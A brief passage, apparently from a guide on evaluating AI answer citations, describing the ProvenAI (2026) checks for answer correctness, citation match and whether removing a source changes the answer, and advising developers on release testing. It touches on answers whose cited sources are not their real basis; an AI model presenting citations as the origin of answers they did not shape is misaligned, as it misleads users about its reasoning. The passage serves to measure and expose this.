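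*ProvenAI* (2026) reports separately whether the answer is correct, whether its citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations. A developer can measure all three on a few hundred questions before release and after each model change, and use the support check on live answers. If the answers stay the same when the evidence changes, the developer should present the citations as further reading that agrees with the answers, not as their origin.
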